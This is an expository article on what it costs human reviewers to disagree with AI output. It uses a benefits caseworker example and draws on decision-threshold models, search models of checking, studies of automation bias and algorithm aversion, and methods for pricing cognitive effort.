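# Measuring what it costs people to disagree with an AI system

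## What disagreeing with an AI system involves

People who review an AI system's output can accept, challenge, edit or reject it. Accepting usually takes a click. The other responses take time and effort, and some expose the reviewer to blame. The cost of disagreeing is everything a reviewer gives up by not accepting the output. It helps explain why AI errors get through human review even when the reviewer has full authority to stop them. Research on this cost comes from behavioral economics, human-computer interaction and the psychology of decision-making.

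A caseworker in a benefits office might use an AI system that extracts figures from an applicant's payslips, tenancy agreement and bank statements, calculates a monthly payment and drafts the decision letter. The caseworker sees the finished draft and a button to approve it.

Disagreement starts with a suspicion, such as that the rent in the draft looks high for the area. To check it, the caseworker opens the scanned tenancy agreement, finds the clause on rent and works out whether the sum includes heating, which the benefit rules may treat separately. The caseworker then has to decide whether the draft is wrong, and the documents don't always settle this. The agreement may be out of date, and the bank statements may show a different sum leaving the account. If the draft seems wrong, the caseworker has to change the figure, recalculate the payment and rewrite the part of the letter that explains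 it. Afterwards the caseworker may have to justify the change by typing a reason into a box, explaining it to a supervisor or defending it when the applicant appeals.

These steps give the cost its three parts. *Checking cost* is the time and mental effort needed to find out whether an output is wrong. It includes the attentive reading needed to notice a possible error, so it applies to every draft the caseworker reads properly, including the many that turn out to be fine. *Correction cost* is the time and effort needed to change or replace an output once the reviewer thinks it is wrong, so it applies only to drafts the caseworker has already decided against. *Accountability cost* is the extra blame, liability, explanation or loss of standing that a reviewer expects from having gone against the AI. It is measured relative to approving the draft, since a supervisor may also blame a caseworker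 who approved a wrong payment. In an office that punishes rubber-stamping, the difference could even be negative and push people towards disagreeing.

The three parts can vary independently. Linking each figure to its source line makes checking easier, but correction takes as much work as before. A caseworker who discards the draft and does the case from scratch skips the checking but spends much more effort on correction. One who challenges the draft by sending it back with a query passes the correction to someone else, but may still have to explain the query.

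### Four outcomes of a review

The AI's output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use this division to define two errors, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance, which leaves an escaped error |
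| **Reviewer disagrees** | Underreliance | Appropriate disagreement, which catches the error if the correction is right |

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or changing one that is right. An *escaped error* is an AI error still present in the work after human review. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct. An *override* is a final decision that differs from what the AI recommended, and it can be good or bad. If a caseworker challenges the AI but then gives in, that is not an override, even though the challenge took time and effort.

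The table leaves out two distinctions that matter for measurement. Overreliance includes both the caseworker who never noticed anything odd about the rent and the one who noticed but accepted the figure anyway. A reviewer can also reject a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong one. This removes the AI's error but leaves the payment wrong, so a careful count separates such cases from those in which the reviewer corrects the figure.

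How often reviewers override an AI system is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reviewers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each next to a figure presented as the AI's reading of the table, and judged whether the figure was correct. Each reviewer was scored on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. Two reviewers who each reject four figures have the same override rate, but one may have flagged all four errors (100 percent), while the other flagged only one (25 percent) and rejected all three right figures. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a reviewer who accepts every figure gets three of the seven tables right and catches no errors. The paper therefore reports the two mistakes separately, as "undercorrection" (the share of wrong figures that a reviewer accepts)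 and "overcorrection" (the share of right figures that a reviewer rejects). One minus undercorrection is the share of errors that reviewers flag. The catch rate can be no higher than that share, because a reviewer may flag an error without fixing it.

### Effort against accuracy

The idea that people economize on effort when they make decisions is much older than AI review. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, treated the choice of a decision method as a trade-off between the effort that a method takes and the accuracy it delivers. To measure effort they broke each method down into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the operations. For accuracy they needed a yardstick, and took a thorough method that weights every attribute of every option by its importance, adds up the results and picks the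 option with the highest total. A shortcut's score was then the part of the distance between random choice and the thorough method that it managed to cover:

relative accuracy = (value of the shortcut's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the thorough method's choice − value of a random choice)

Payne and colleagues simulated ten methods, including the thorough one and random choice, on 200 randomly generated problems in each of 288 conditions. One shortcut picks the option that scores best on the most important attribute and ignores the other attributes. Where attributes differed widely in importance, it reached about 90 percent relative accuracy with about 40 percent of the thorough method's effort. Shortcuts compared even better under time limits. With the tightest limit, 50 operations, the thorough method's relative accuracy fell from 1.0 to about 0.2 in one type of problem,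 because time ran out before it had looked at all the options. The accuracy of a method that eliminates options attribute by attribute fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. No shortcut did well in every condition. In two further experiments, Payne and colleagues recorded how people worked through such problems. People adapted their methods to the problem and the time available, largely in line with the simulation's results.

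A caseworker who checks only the rent and the final payment isn't necessarily being lazy. If most serious errors show up in those two places, checking them may catch nearly as much as a full check for a fraction of the work. But the caseworker will always miss errors in the figures they skip, which is a reason to expect the missed errors to follow a pattern.

Payne and colleagues studied choices among options, with no adviser offering a ready-made answer, so their work fits AI review imperfectly. Vasconcelos and colleagues included the adviser. In their account, a person working with an AI can engage with the task, by doing it alone or verifying the AI's output, or can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort. People weigh the effort and benefits of each option, and they overrely when engaging doesn't seem worth it. We should therefore expect some people to skip verifying when it takes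 about as much work as doing the task unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on mazes and concluded that overreliance is a strategic choice that responds to effort and rewards, not an inevitable result of human cognition.

### Two biases that predict opposite mistakes

Researchers who studied automation in settings such as aviation described similar behavior as a bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong output, as when the caseworker approves the misread rent. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the caseworker misses a second income that the draft leaves out but is plainly visible in the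 bank statements.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Its explanation centers on attention. Complacency in monitoring an automated system, a closely related problem, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This is compatible with explaining the bias by what people give up in order to check. A busy person who checks the system's output has to take time or attention from other tasks, and being told to watch for errors doesn't reduce the amount.

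*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which examined its causes. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast real applicants' later success. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others got feedback on their own forecasts, or on both their own and the model's, or skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm more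 quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Giving people some control seems to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Automation bias leads to overreliance, in which people accept AI output they should reject and let errors through, while algorithm aversion leads to underreliance, in which they override output they should accept. An office that guards against the wrong one will make things worse, for instance by urging staff to be more skeptical when they already discard good drafts.

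Evidence is mixed on whether people more often follow incorrect AI advice or reject correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe overreliance as the most frequent error in empirical studies of people making decisions with AI. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which measured both errors in one experiment with a West Point sample and a general public sample, found that people rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice was about 45 percent in one sample and 44 percent in the other, while the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0 and 3.9 percent. The gap is wide, though the experiment counted only errors of commission and so left out part of what automation bias covers.

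Differences between the situations probably account for much of the conflict. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment saw the right answer after every forecast, so the model's mistakes were obvious, whereas a caseworker rarely learns what the right payment would have been. Participants also had to make their own ten forecasts whichever option they chose, so preferring their own judgment took no extra work. A caseworker who prefers their own judgment has to rewrite a letter. Aversion that is clear when disagreeing takes no extra work may not show in people's behavior when it takes a lot.

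### Cost is not trust

Trust here means the reviewer's belief about how likely the AI's output is to be right. The cost of disagreeing is what it takes to act on a doubt. The caseworker may be fairly sure that the AI has misread the rent but still approve the draft because the difference is small, the scan is hard to read and other applicants are waiting. Someone who saw only the approval would mistake it for trust. Conversely, a reviewer who thinks highly of the system may still check a figure when the source is right beside it on the screen. The *decision threshold* is how probable an error has to seem before a reviewer disagrees. It depends on the costs, so two people with the same opinion of the AI can have very different thresholds.

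Vasconcelos and colleagues name trust as a separate factor and leave it out of their account. Beck and colleagues have evidence on both trust and the effort of correcting the AI. A week before the task, they surveyed some of their reviewers about attitudes to AI and automation, which is at least close to trust, and the reviewers with warmer attitudes accepted more wrong figures. In the task, half of the reviewers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value and made fewer corrections. Beck and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so there is no reason to think that the people who had to type trusted the AI more to begin with, and the extra work is the natural explanation. The finding about attitudes is weaker evidence, because nobody can assign attitudes at random and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

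A manager who wants fewer AI errors to get past staff needs to know whether staff believe the wrong outputs or doubt them but let them through. A warning that the AI makes mistakes can make staff doubt its output, but it does little for a caseworker who already believes that the figure is wrong.

### Why put a number on it

Laws and companies both rely on people being able to override AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in 2026). According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies count on the same ability when they send AI drafts to an employee who can reject them.

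Two benefits offices could have the same AI system and the same override button, yet their staff might use the button at different rates. In one office, the caseworker clicks on a figure, sees its source and types over the mistake, and the software updates the payment and the letter. In the other, rejecting a draft clears the whole form, and the caseworker must write a justification and is named on a weekly list of exceptions. Both offices can truthfully say that a human can overturn any decision, but they are unlikely to catch the same errors. Counting overrides wouldn't show which office has the problem, because a low count could mean that the AI is accurate or that staff have stopped bothering to correct it. Estimating the time or money each disagreement takes would show the difference, and an office could do this before wrong payments go out.

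## A model of when a reviewer checks and when a reviewer disagrees

The caseworker who suspects the rent figure is wrong has to decide how long to spend checking it, and then whether to change the draft if some doubt remains. Simple models of these two decisions show how the minutes of effort involved lead to errors that escape review. The models assume that reviewers weigh effort against benefit, an assumption Vasconcelos and colleagues also made in their maze experiments.

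### The threshold for disagreeing

Start with a caseworker who has finished checking and still isn't sure. Let p be the probability, in the caseworker's own judgment, that the draft is wrong. Three other amounts matter, all in minutes of the caseworker's time:

- L is the caseworker's loss if a wrong draft passes.
- F is the caseworker's loss if they replace a draft that was right.
- k is the correction cost.

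Blame and embarrassment count too, at however many minutes the caseworker would give up to avoid them.

Accepting the draft costs L if it is wrong, so the expected cost is pL. Disagreeing costs k either way, plus F if the draft was right, so the expected cost is k + (1 − p)F. Disagreeing is cheaper when pL is greater than k + (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

disagree when p > (F + k) ÷ (L + F)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose L is 100 minutes and F is 20. If correction takes no time, the caseworker should disagree once the chance of an error passes 17 percent. The threshold rises to 25 percent if correction takes 10 minutes and 50 percent if it takes 40. Once k reaches L, the threshold is 100 percent and no amount of doubt justifies a correction. The formula fits Beck and colleagues' finding that reviewers who had to type in the right value, which raised k, made fewer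 corrections.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a physician should treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit/harm), so a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving when the chance of disease exceeds 10 percent. For the caseworker, the benefit of correcting a wrong draft is L − k, and the harm of changing a correct one is F + k. Correction cost therefore both reduces the benefit and adds to the harm.

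The formula assumes that the caseworker's replacement for a wrong draft is right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their model, a person either accepts an AI recommendation or solves the task alone, with probability a of being right. A correct final decision earns 1, an incorrect one loses β, and solving the task alone subtracts λ for the effort. The person should accept whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least a − λ ÷ (1 + β). With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, someone who never makes mistakes should accept any recommendation with at least a 75 percent chance of being right, and so knowingly accepts some with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. For someone who is right 90 percent of the time, the cut-off falls to 65 percent.

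Bansal and colleagues assume that the AI's stated confidence is accurate, that people believe it, and that people are equally good at every case. The last assumption is doubtful for benefit claims. If caseworkers do worst on the same complicated tenancy agreements that the AI handles badly, they have reason to accept more of its drafts in those cases than the formula implies.

### Reading a price from behavior

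The formula also works backwards. Suppose an office knows roughly how likely each draft was to be wrong, and sees that a caseworker starts correcting drafts at a probability of p*. Solving for k gives:

k = p*(L + F) − F

With L at 100 and F at 20, a caseworker who starts correcting at 40 percent is behaving as if each correction took 28 minutes. If the software log shows that corrections take 8 minutes, the other 20 might reflect the written justification, the conversation with a supervisor, or dislike of the task. The inferred k includes everything the caseworker expects to give up by correcting, so it is more informative than the logged time but harder to interpret. A penalty that applies only to mistakes made against the AI's advice would raise F instead of k. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this possibility.

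The calculation needs values for L and F from another source. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study the general problem of inferring what someone cares about from their yes-or-no decisions. Such a decision has four possible costs, one for each combination of choice and truth. Laidlaw and Russell prove that these costs affect behavior only through a single number, the threshold. Substituting the caseworker's four costs into their expression gives the formula above. The threshold alone can't determine L, F and the correction cost. If the caseworker's real loss from a wrong draft is 60 minutes instead of 100, the same 40 percent threshold implies a correction cost of 12 minutes, less than half the earlier figure.

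Only doubtful drafts provide information about k. If every draft is either obviously right or obviously wrong, a caseworker with a k of zero and one with a k of 40 minutes make identical decisions, and recording more decisions cannot tell them apart. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the precision wanted, and shrinks as more cases fall near the threshold. In the caseworker example, an error of 5 percentage points in p* moves the estimate of k by 6 minutes.

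A harder problem is that p* should be the caseworker's own probability, but the office usually has only its own estimate. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that researchers who study doctors, judges and managers know neither their preferences nor all the information they had. Suppose the caseworker starts correcting once a draft is 40 percent likely to be wrong, but believes the probability is only 20 percent. The true correction cost is then 4 minutes, but an office that assumed the caseworker's beliefs were accurate would estimate it at 28. The office would then simplify the correction form when it should have told staff how often the AI is wrong.

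Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians, written cases of suspected pulmonary embolism and of leukemia that might relapse. They varied the benefits and harms of treatment, which set the threshold for treating. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the basic model predicts. But a formula that included intuition and anticipated regret fitted the physicians' individual choices better than the plain cost-benefit formula did, even though the researchers had told them at the start what the plain formula recommended. So an inferred k is best treated as the value that fits a person's behavior, which may include a good deal of regret that a time log would not record.

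### How long a reviewer should check

The threshold formula takes p as given, but checking changes p. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. Lijo, an independent researcher, takes the mathematics from B. O. Koopman, who worked on search problems for the US Navy in the 1940s. The model has five quantities:

- q is the AI's error rate, meaning the chance that a draft contains an error.
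- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once found.
- c is what an escaped error costs later, also in minutes.

If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, reviewers find 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

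Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. At the start, the chance of finding an error is about q/κ per minute, and finding one saves c − R, because the reviewer pays for a repair instead of the later damage. Checking therefore pays only if q is above a cut-off, which Lijo writes as q† ("q-dagger"):

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

If the AI's error rate is below q†, the reviewer should pass the draft unread. If it is above, the reviewer should continue until the chance that the draft contains an error they have missed has fallen to q†. With ln for the natural logarithm, this takes:

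V = κ ln(q ÷ q†)

The share of drafts that go out with an error is then q†, whatever the AI's error rate was to begin with.

Take κ = 5, R = 10 and an AI that gets 10 percent of drafts wrong. If the reviewer bears the full cost of an escaped error, say 600 minutes, q† is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 percent. The reviewer checks each draft for about 12.3 minutes and 0.85 percent of drafts go out wrong. If the reviewer bears only 100 of those minutes, q† is 5 ÷ 90. The reviewer checks for about 2.9 minutes and 5.6 percent go out wrong. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

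| AI error rate | Checking time if the reviewer bears 600 minutes | Drafts that go out wrong | Catch rate | Checking time if the reviewer bears 100 minutes | Drafts that go out wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 97% | 8.4 min | 5.6% | 81% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 92% | 2.9 min | 5.6% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 15% | none | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 0% | none | 0.5% | 0% |

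When the AI's error rate falls from 30 percent to 1 percent, the reviewer with 600 minutes at stake saves 17 minutes a draft by checking less, but the finished work is no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile. Over the same improvement, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 97 percent to 15 percent. The reviewer is behaving sensibly, but a manager who saw only the catch rate would conclude that staff had become careless.

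Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. If linking each figure to its source halves κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer with 600 minutes at stake and a 10 percent error rate checks for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and escapes also halve, to 0.42 percent. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the reviewer checks for longer with the links, 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because a short check is now more likely to catch an error.

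The time it takes to correct an error also affects whether the reviewer checks at all. In the 100-minute case, if a repair took 50 minutes instead of 10, q† would rise to 10 percent and the reviewer would stop checking, because there is little point in looking for errors that take too long to fix.

Before an office can decide that nobody needs to check, it has to show that the error rate is below q†. Lijo calculates that, for a q† of 0.85 percent, being 95 percent confident of this takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task.

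### The reviewer's stakes and the institution's

Both reviewers in the worked case minimize their own expected minutes, but one bears all of the damage while the other bears a sixth and leaves the rest to the office or the applicant. The second reviewer saves about 10 minutes a draft on checking and repairs compared with the first, but causes about 28 minutes of extra damage, so everyone together is 18 minutes worse off per draft. If the second reviewer's share of the damage fell to 60 minutes, they wouldn't check at all.

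Misplaced trust produces the same behavior. Checking time depends on the error rate and the stakes only through their product, q(c − R). A reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will check for exactly as long as one who knows the true error rate but has a tenth as much to lose. Checking time alone therefore can't distinguish the two reviewers, though they need different remedies. Lijo notices this ambiguity in a well-known experiment with management consultants, who worked faster with AI and got more answers wrong on a task chosen to be difficult for it. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have had little to lose from a wrong answer. Telling participants the true error rate, or varying the stakes, would help separate these explanations.

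Lijo also calculates the loss from misplaced trust. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, lets through m times as many errors. The total loss per draft, including later damage, is then κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. With κ at 5 and m at 10, the loss is 33.5 minutes, even though the reviewer spends about 12 fewer minutes on the review. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. In this model, being too suspicious is much better than being too trusting, but the model leaves out one of the main harms of suspicion, damage to drafts that were right.

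Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, reach the same kind of cut-off by treating reviewers as a team with a queue of work, in which each minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. The reviewer glances at a draft, forms an impression of its risk from clues such as a missing calculation or a vague citation, and checks it only if the risk exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the value of a minute of reviewer time, multiplied by the average number of minutes it takes to find an error and divided by the loss from an error that gets through. The value of a minute rises with the queue, whereas in Lijo's model it is constant.

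When risky drafts become more common, reviewers spend longer checking, the queue grows, each minute of checking causes more delay, and the cut-off rises. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the cut-off from about 11 percent to 33 percent, so drafts with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which used to be checked, now go through unread. An end-of-month rush in a benefits office could have this effect without any change in what staff believe or how much they care. Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that review cannot find, such as a rent figure that matches a forged agreement, and these set a minimum escape rate.

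### What the search model depends on

The model's simple results depend largely on the assumption that errors turn up at a constant rate for as long as the reviewer looks. Lijo also tried detection curves that start faster or slower. With those curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves instead of staying constant. Misplaced trust still didn't make the work slower or more accurate in any of 12 comparisons. That conclusion assumes only that more checking finds at least as many errors, so it is safer to rely on than the exact numbers.

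Lijo also assumes that reviewers read for the full V minutes even if they find the error early. If they stop as soon as they find it, escapes in the 600-minute case fall slightly as the AI gets worse, from 0.84 percent of drafts at a 2 percent error rate to 0.60 percent at 30 percent. Allowing several errors per draft would probably matter more, because a reviewer who stops after finding one leaves the others in place.

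The search model also assumes that reviewers never "find" an error that isn't there. But people do, and in the West Point and general public samples described earlier, rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. The model therefore covers only overreliance, and an office worried about staff who spoil good drafts needs the threshold formula and its F.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller AI model. Each brief had nine figures for three companies, taken from filings made after the models' training data was collected. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes spent and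 each error that got through as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At a 2 percent error rate, three in four reviews involved no lookups. About half covered every line at 5 percent, and all of them did from 10 percent upwards. The average followed the model's logarithmic curve reasonably well, but no single review did. A smooth curve fitted to averages from a whole office could therefore hide a split between people who read everything and people who read nothing.

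Partial checks would have helped, since a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors. The reviewer lost less than a minute per draft by ignoring partial checks when the error rate was 2 percent, and about four minutes when it was 5 percent.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent and told it that the rate was 3 percent. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer fixed every error that its lookups exposed, so errors got through only where it hadn't looked. A warning to treat the drafter's track record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

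The experiment supports the claim that misplaced trust makes review faster and worse. It couldn't test whether escapes stay at q† as the AI improves, because nine lookups covered everything and left nothing to miss. As Lijo says, it also shows nothing directly about people. The reviewer was given its costs in its instructions and did the arithmetic, whereas a caseworker has to guess the costs, gets tired, and may not think about error rates at all.

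### Doing the work, checking it or passing it unread

In Lijo's model, the reviewer always starts from an AI draft. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of doing the task by hand. A worker in the second model chooses what share of tasks to give the AI and how much effort to put into checking the results, and redoes any task where they find an error. The best plan is always to do every task by hand, give the AI every task and check the results, or give the AI every task and accept the results unchecked.

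Switches between plans can be abrupt because, once the worker has settled on the best amount of checking, each task handed to the AI brings the same net gain or loss compared with doing it by hand. The worker should hand over every task if there is a gain, however small, and none if there is a loss. A small difference in ability that turns a slight loss into a slight gain therefore moves the worker from handing over no tasks to handing over all of them.

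Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that gets 65 percent of tasks right and workers who get 75 percent right by hand. A worker gains 8 points for a success, loses 6 for a failure, and loses 1 point for checking at full effort. Suppose two fast workers also lose only 1 point for doing a task by hand. At full effort, the first would find 40 percent of the AI's errors and the second 42 percent. The first does every task by hand, while the second gives every task to the AI and checks at about three-quarters of full effort. The second worker's tasks succeed about 74 percent of the time, slightly below the first worker's 75 percent. Better checking can therefore make relying on the AI worthwhile before it makes the results as accurate as working by hand.

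Workers who are poor at checking can switch straight from doing tasks by hand to passing the AI's work unread. For example, workers who would find only a fifth of the AI's errors even at full effort lose 1.4 points on average when they pass its work unread instead of doing the task by hand, because their chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. They therefore do the task by hand if that costs 1.35 points, but pass everything unread if it costs 1.45, which lowers their success rate from 75 to 65 percent.

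In the example, a worker who passes a task unread gains 0.05 points, while the institution loses about 2.2. The institution has 26 points at stake on each task and counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. This result depends on the difference between their stakes. If both valued outcomes and effort identically, and the worker judged the AI's accuracy correctly, access to the AI could never leave the institution worse off, because the worker could always do the task by hand.

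A more accurate AI can make results worse for the same reason. Suppose its accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent. A poor checker now loses 0.7 points by passing work unread, instead of 1.4. A poor checker who works fast, and who used to give up 1 point to do each task by hand, will now pass the AI's work unread instead. That worker's success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. Paying reviewers to stay vigilant would counter this by giving them more reason to check.

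In the basic model, the switch from passing work unread to checking it is more gradual. A worker whose ability is just high enough to make checking worthwhile checks only a little, and effort rises with ability from there. This result assumes that the first moments of checking are the most productive. When Huang and colleagues assumed instead that a little checking finds almost nothing, effort jumped from zero to a substantial amount. The caseworker's situation looks more like the second version, because opening the scanned agreement and finding the rent clause takes several minutes, and a caseworker who stops halfway catches nothing.

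Other changes make the jumps less abrupt. If relying heavily on the AI becomes steadily more awkward, some workers hand over only part of their tasks. If tasks vary in difficulty, a worker may do some by hand and pass others unread, so their average behavior changes gradually. Unlike variety in difficulty, overestimating the AI enlarges the group of workers who rely on the AI when they shouldn't. A tight time limit also enlarges this group, because it rules out work by hand for people who would have preferred it. In all these versions, some workers still rely on the AI in ways that make sense for them but harm the institution.

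Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's X-ray readings, as an illustration rather than a test. Over 38 cases, the clinician was fully correct in 45 percent when working alone and 39 percent when working with the AI. The AI alone was fully correct in 37 percent. From these figures and the time spent, they infer that the clinician was catching about 9 percent of the AI's errors. According to the model, this clinician should work without the AI. Before fitting the model, they excluded the cases in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong, about 5 percent of the total, because the basic model assumes that people override the AI only when it is wrong. Any office that fits such a model to its own records will have to decide how to handle these cases, and excluding them makes its reviewers look better than they are.

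## Asking people to state a price

An office that infers the correction cost from its override records has to guess what its caseworkers believe and how bad each kind of mistake is for them. An experimenter can avoid some of this guesswork by offering money. If someone would take $3 for a quick task over $4 for a slow one, but wouldn't take $2.50, avoiding the slow task is worth between $1 and $1.50 to them. Their *indifference point* is the payment for the quick task at which they would be equally happy with either task. Researchers estimate it by offering a series of choices or asking for a single bid. They have used both methods with AI systems, but so far to measure how much people value the AI's help rather than the cost of disagreeing with it.

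### A series of choices

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced a procedure called cognitive effort discounting. Participants did the n-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. The 1-back is easy, and the 4-back is hard because the participant has to keep the last four letters in mind and update them with each new letter.

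Participants first practiced every level, so they knew what they were choosing between. They then chose between $2 for repeating a harder level and a smaller sum, starting at $1, for repeating the 1-back. If they picked the harder level, the computer raised the smaller sum, and if they picked the 1-back, the computer lowered it. The first change was 50 cents and each later change was half the one before. After six choices the changes were down to about 1.5 cents, and the computer took the final sum as the indifference point.

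For example, a person might choose the 1-back if it pays at least 98 cents, and otherwise choose the 4-back for $2. They accept the first offer of $1.00 for the 1-back, then refuse $0.50, $0.75, $0.88, $0.94 and $0.97, and the procedure ends at $0.98. Avoiding the 4-back is therefore worth $2.00 − $0.98 = $1.02 to them. This was the average for the 25 younger adults in the first experiment. The average for the 25 older adults was $1.60.

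The choices had real consequences, because the researchers drew one at random and paid the participant to carry it out four more times. Pay depended on maintaining effort, not on accuracy, so participants who expected to do badly at the 4-back had no financial reason to avoid it. Harder levels were still worth less to people after Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and speed.

A price from one task may not apply to another. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* compared effort discounting with two other measures of cognitive effort in six studies with 663 participants, and found no correlation. An office that wants to know how much a caseworker minds rereading a tenancy agreement should therefore ask them to price that work, rather than infer it from their price for an n-back memory task.

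### A single bid

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, proposed in 1964, the participant states the most they would pay for something, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than that amount, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, they buy nothing.

The best bid is the true value, because the bid determines whether people buy but not how much they pay. Bidding low therefore doesn't save them money as it might in ordinary haggling. Suppose an AI's help with a task is worth 30 cents to someone. Bidding 40 cents instead of 30 changes the result only if the price falls between the two, and then they pay more than the help is worth to them. If they bid 20 cents, they miss a bargain whenever the price falls between 20 and 30, and the result is otherwise the same.

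Many people don't follow this reasoning. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott) tested the selling version, in which participants name the lowest price they would accept, using a card that anyone could exchange for $2. The right answer was $2, but many participants misunderstood the rules and named a different price. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023) reports that 16.7 percent answered correctly, compared with 7.9 percent in a replication and about 86 percent in a field experiment by other researchers.

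In Späth's experiment, an object was worth 60 cents to half of the 150 participants and 30 cents to the other half. Only 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second named the best price. The average asking prices, 73 and 54 cents, were too high but in the right order. Späth concludes that the method suits comparisons better than exact valuations. But the average prices differed by only 19 cents, when the true difference was 30.

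### What an AI's explanations are worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted effort discounting for the last of their five maze studies. They recruited 76 people online to find maze exits with help from a simulated AI. The AI always suggested an exit and sometimes explained the suggestion by highlighting its path on the maze or listing the turns. After practicing, participants made five choices between a maze with only the suggestion, which paid 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and an explanation, which paid less. The lower offer started at 50 credits, and the price of the explanation was 100 minus the final offer.

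Half of the participants priced highlighted paths in easy and medium mazes. They gave up 16.96 more credits for the paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, with a 95 percent interval of 5.22 to 28.7. The other half priced highlighted paths and written explanations in medium mazes. They gave up 18.61 more credits for the highlighted paths, with an interval of 9.51 to 27.79. Both results matched the researchers' prediction that people would give up more credits for an explanation when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

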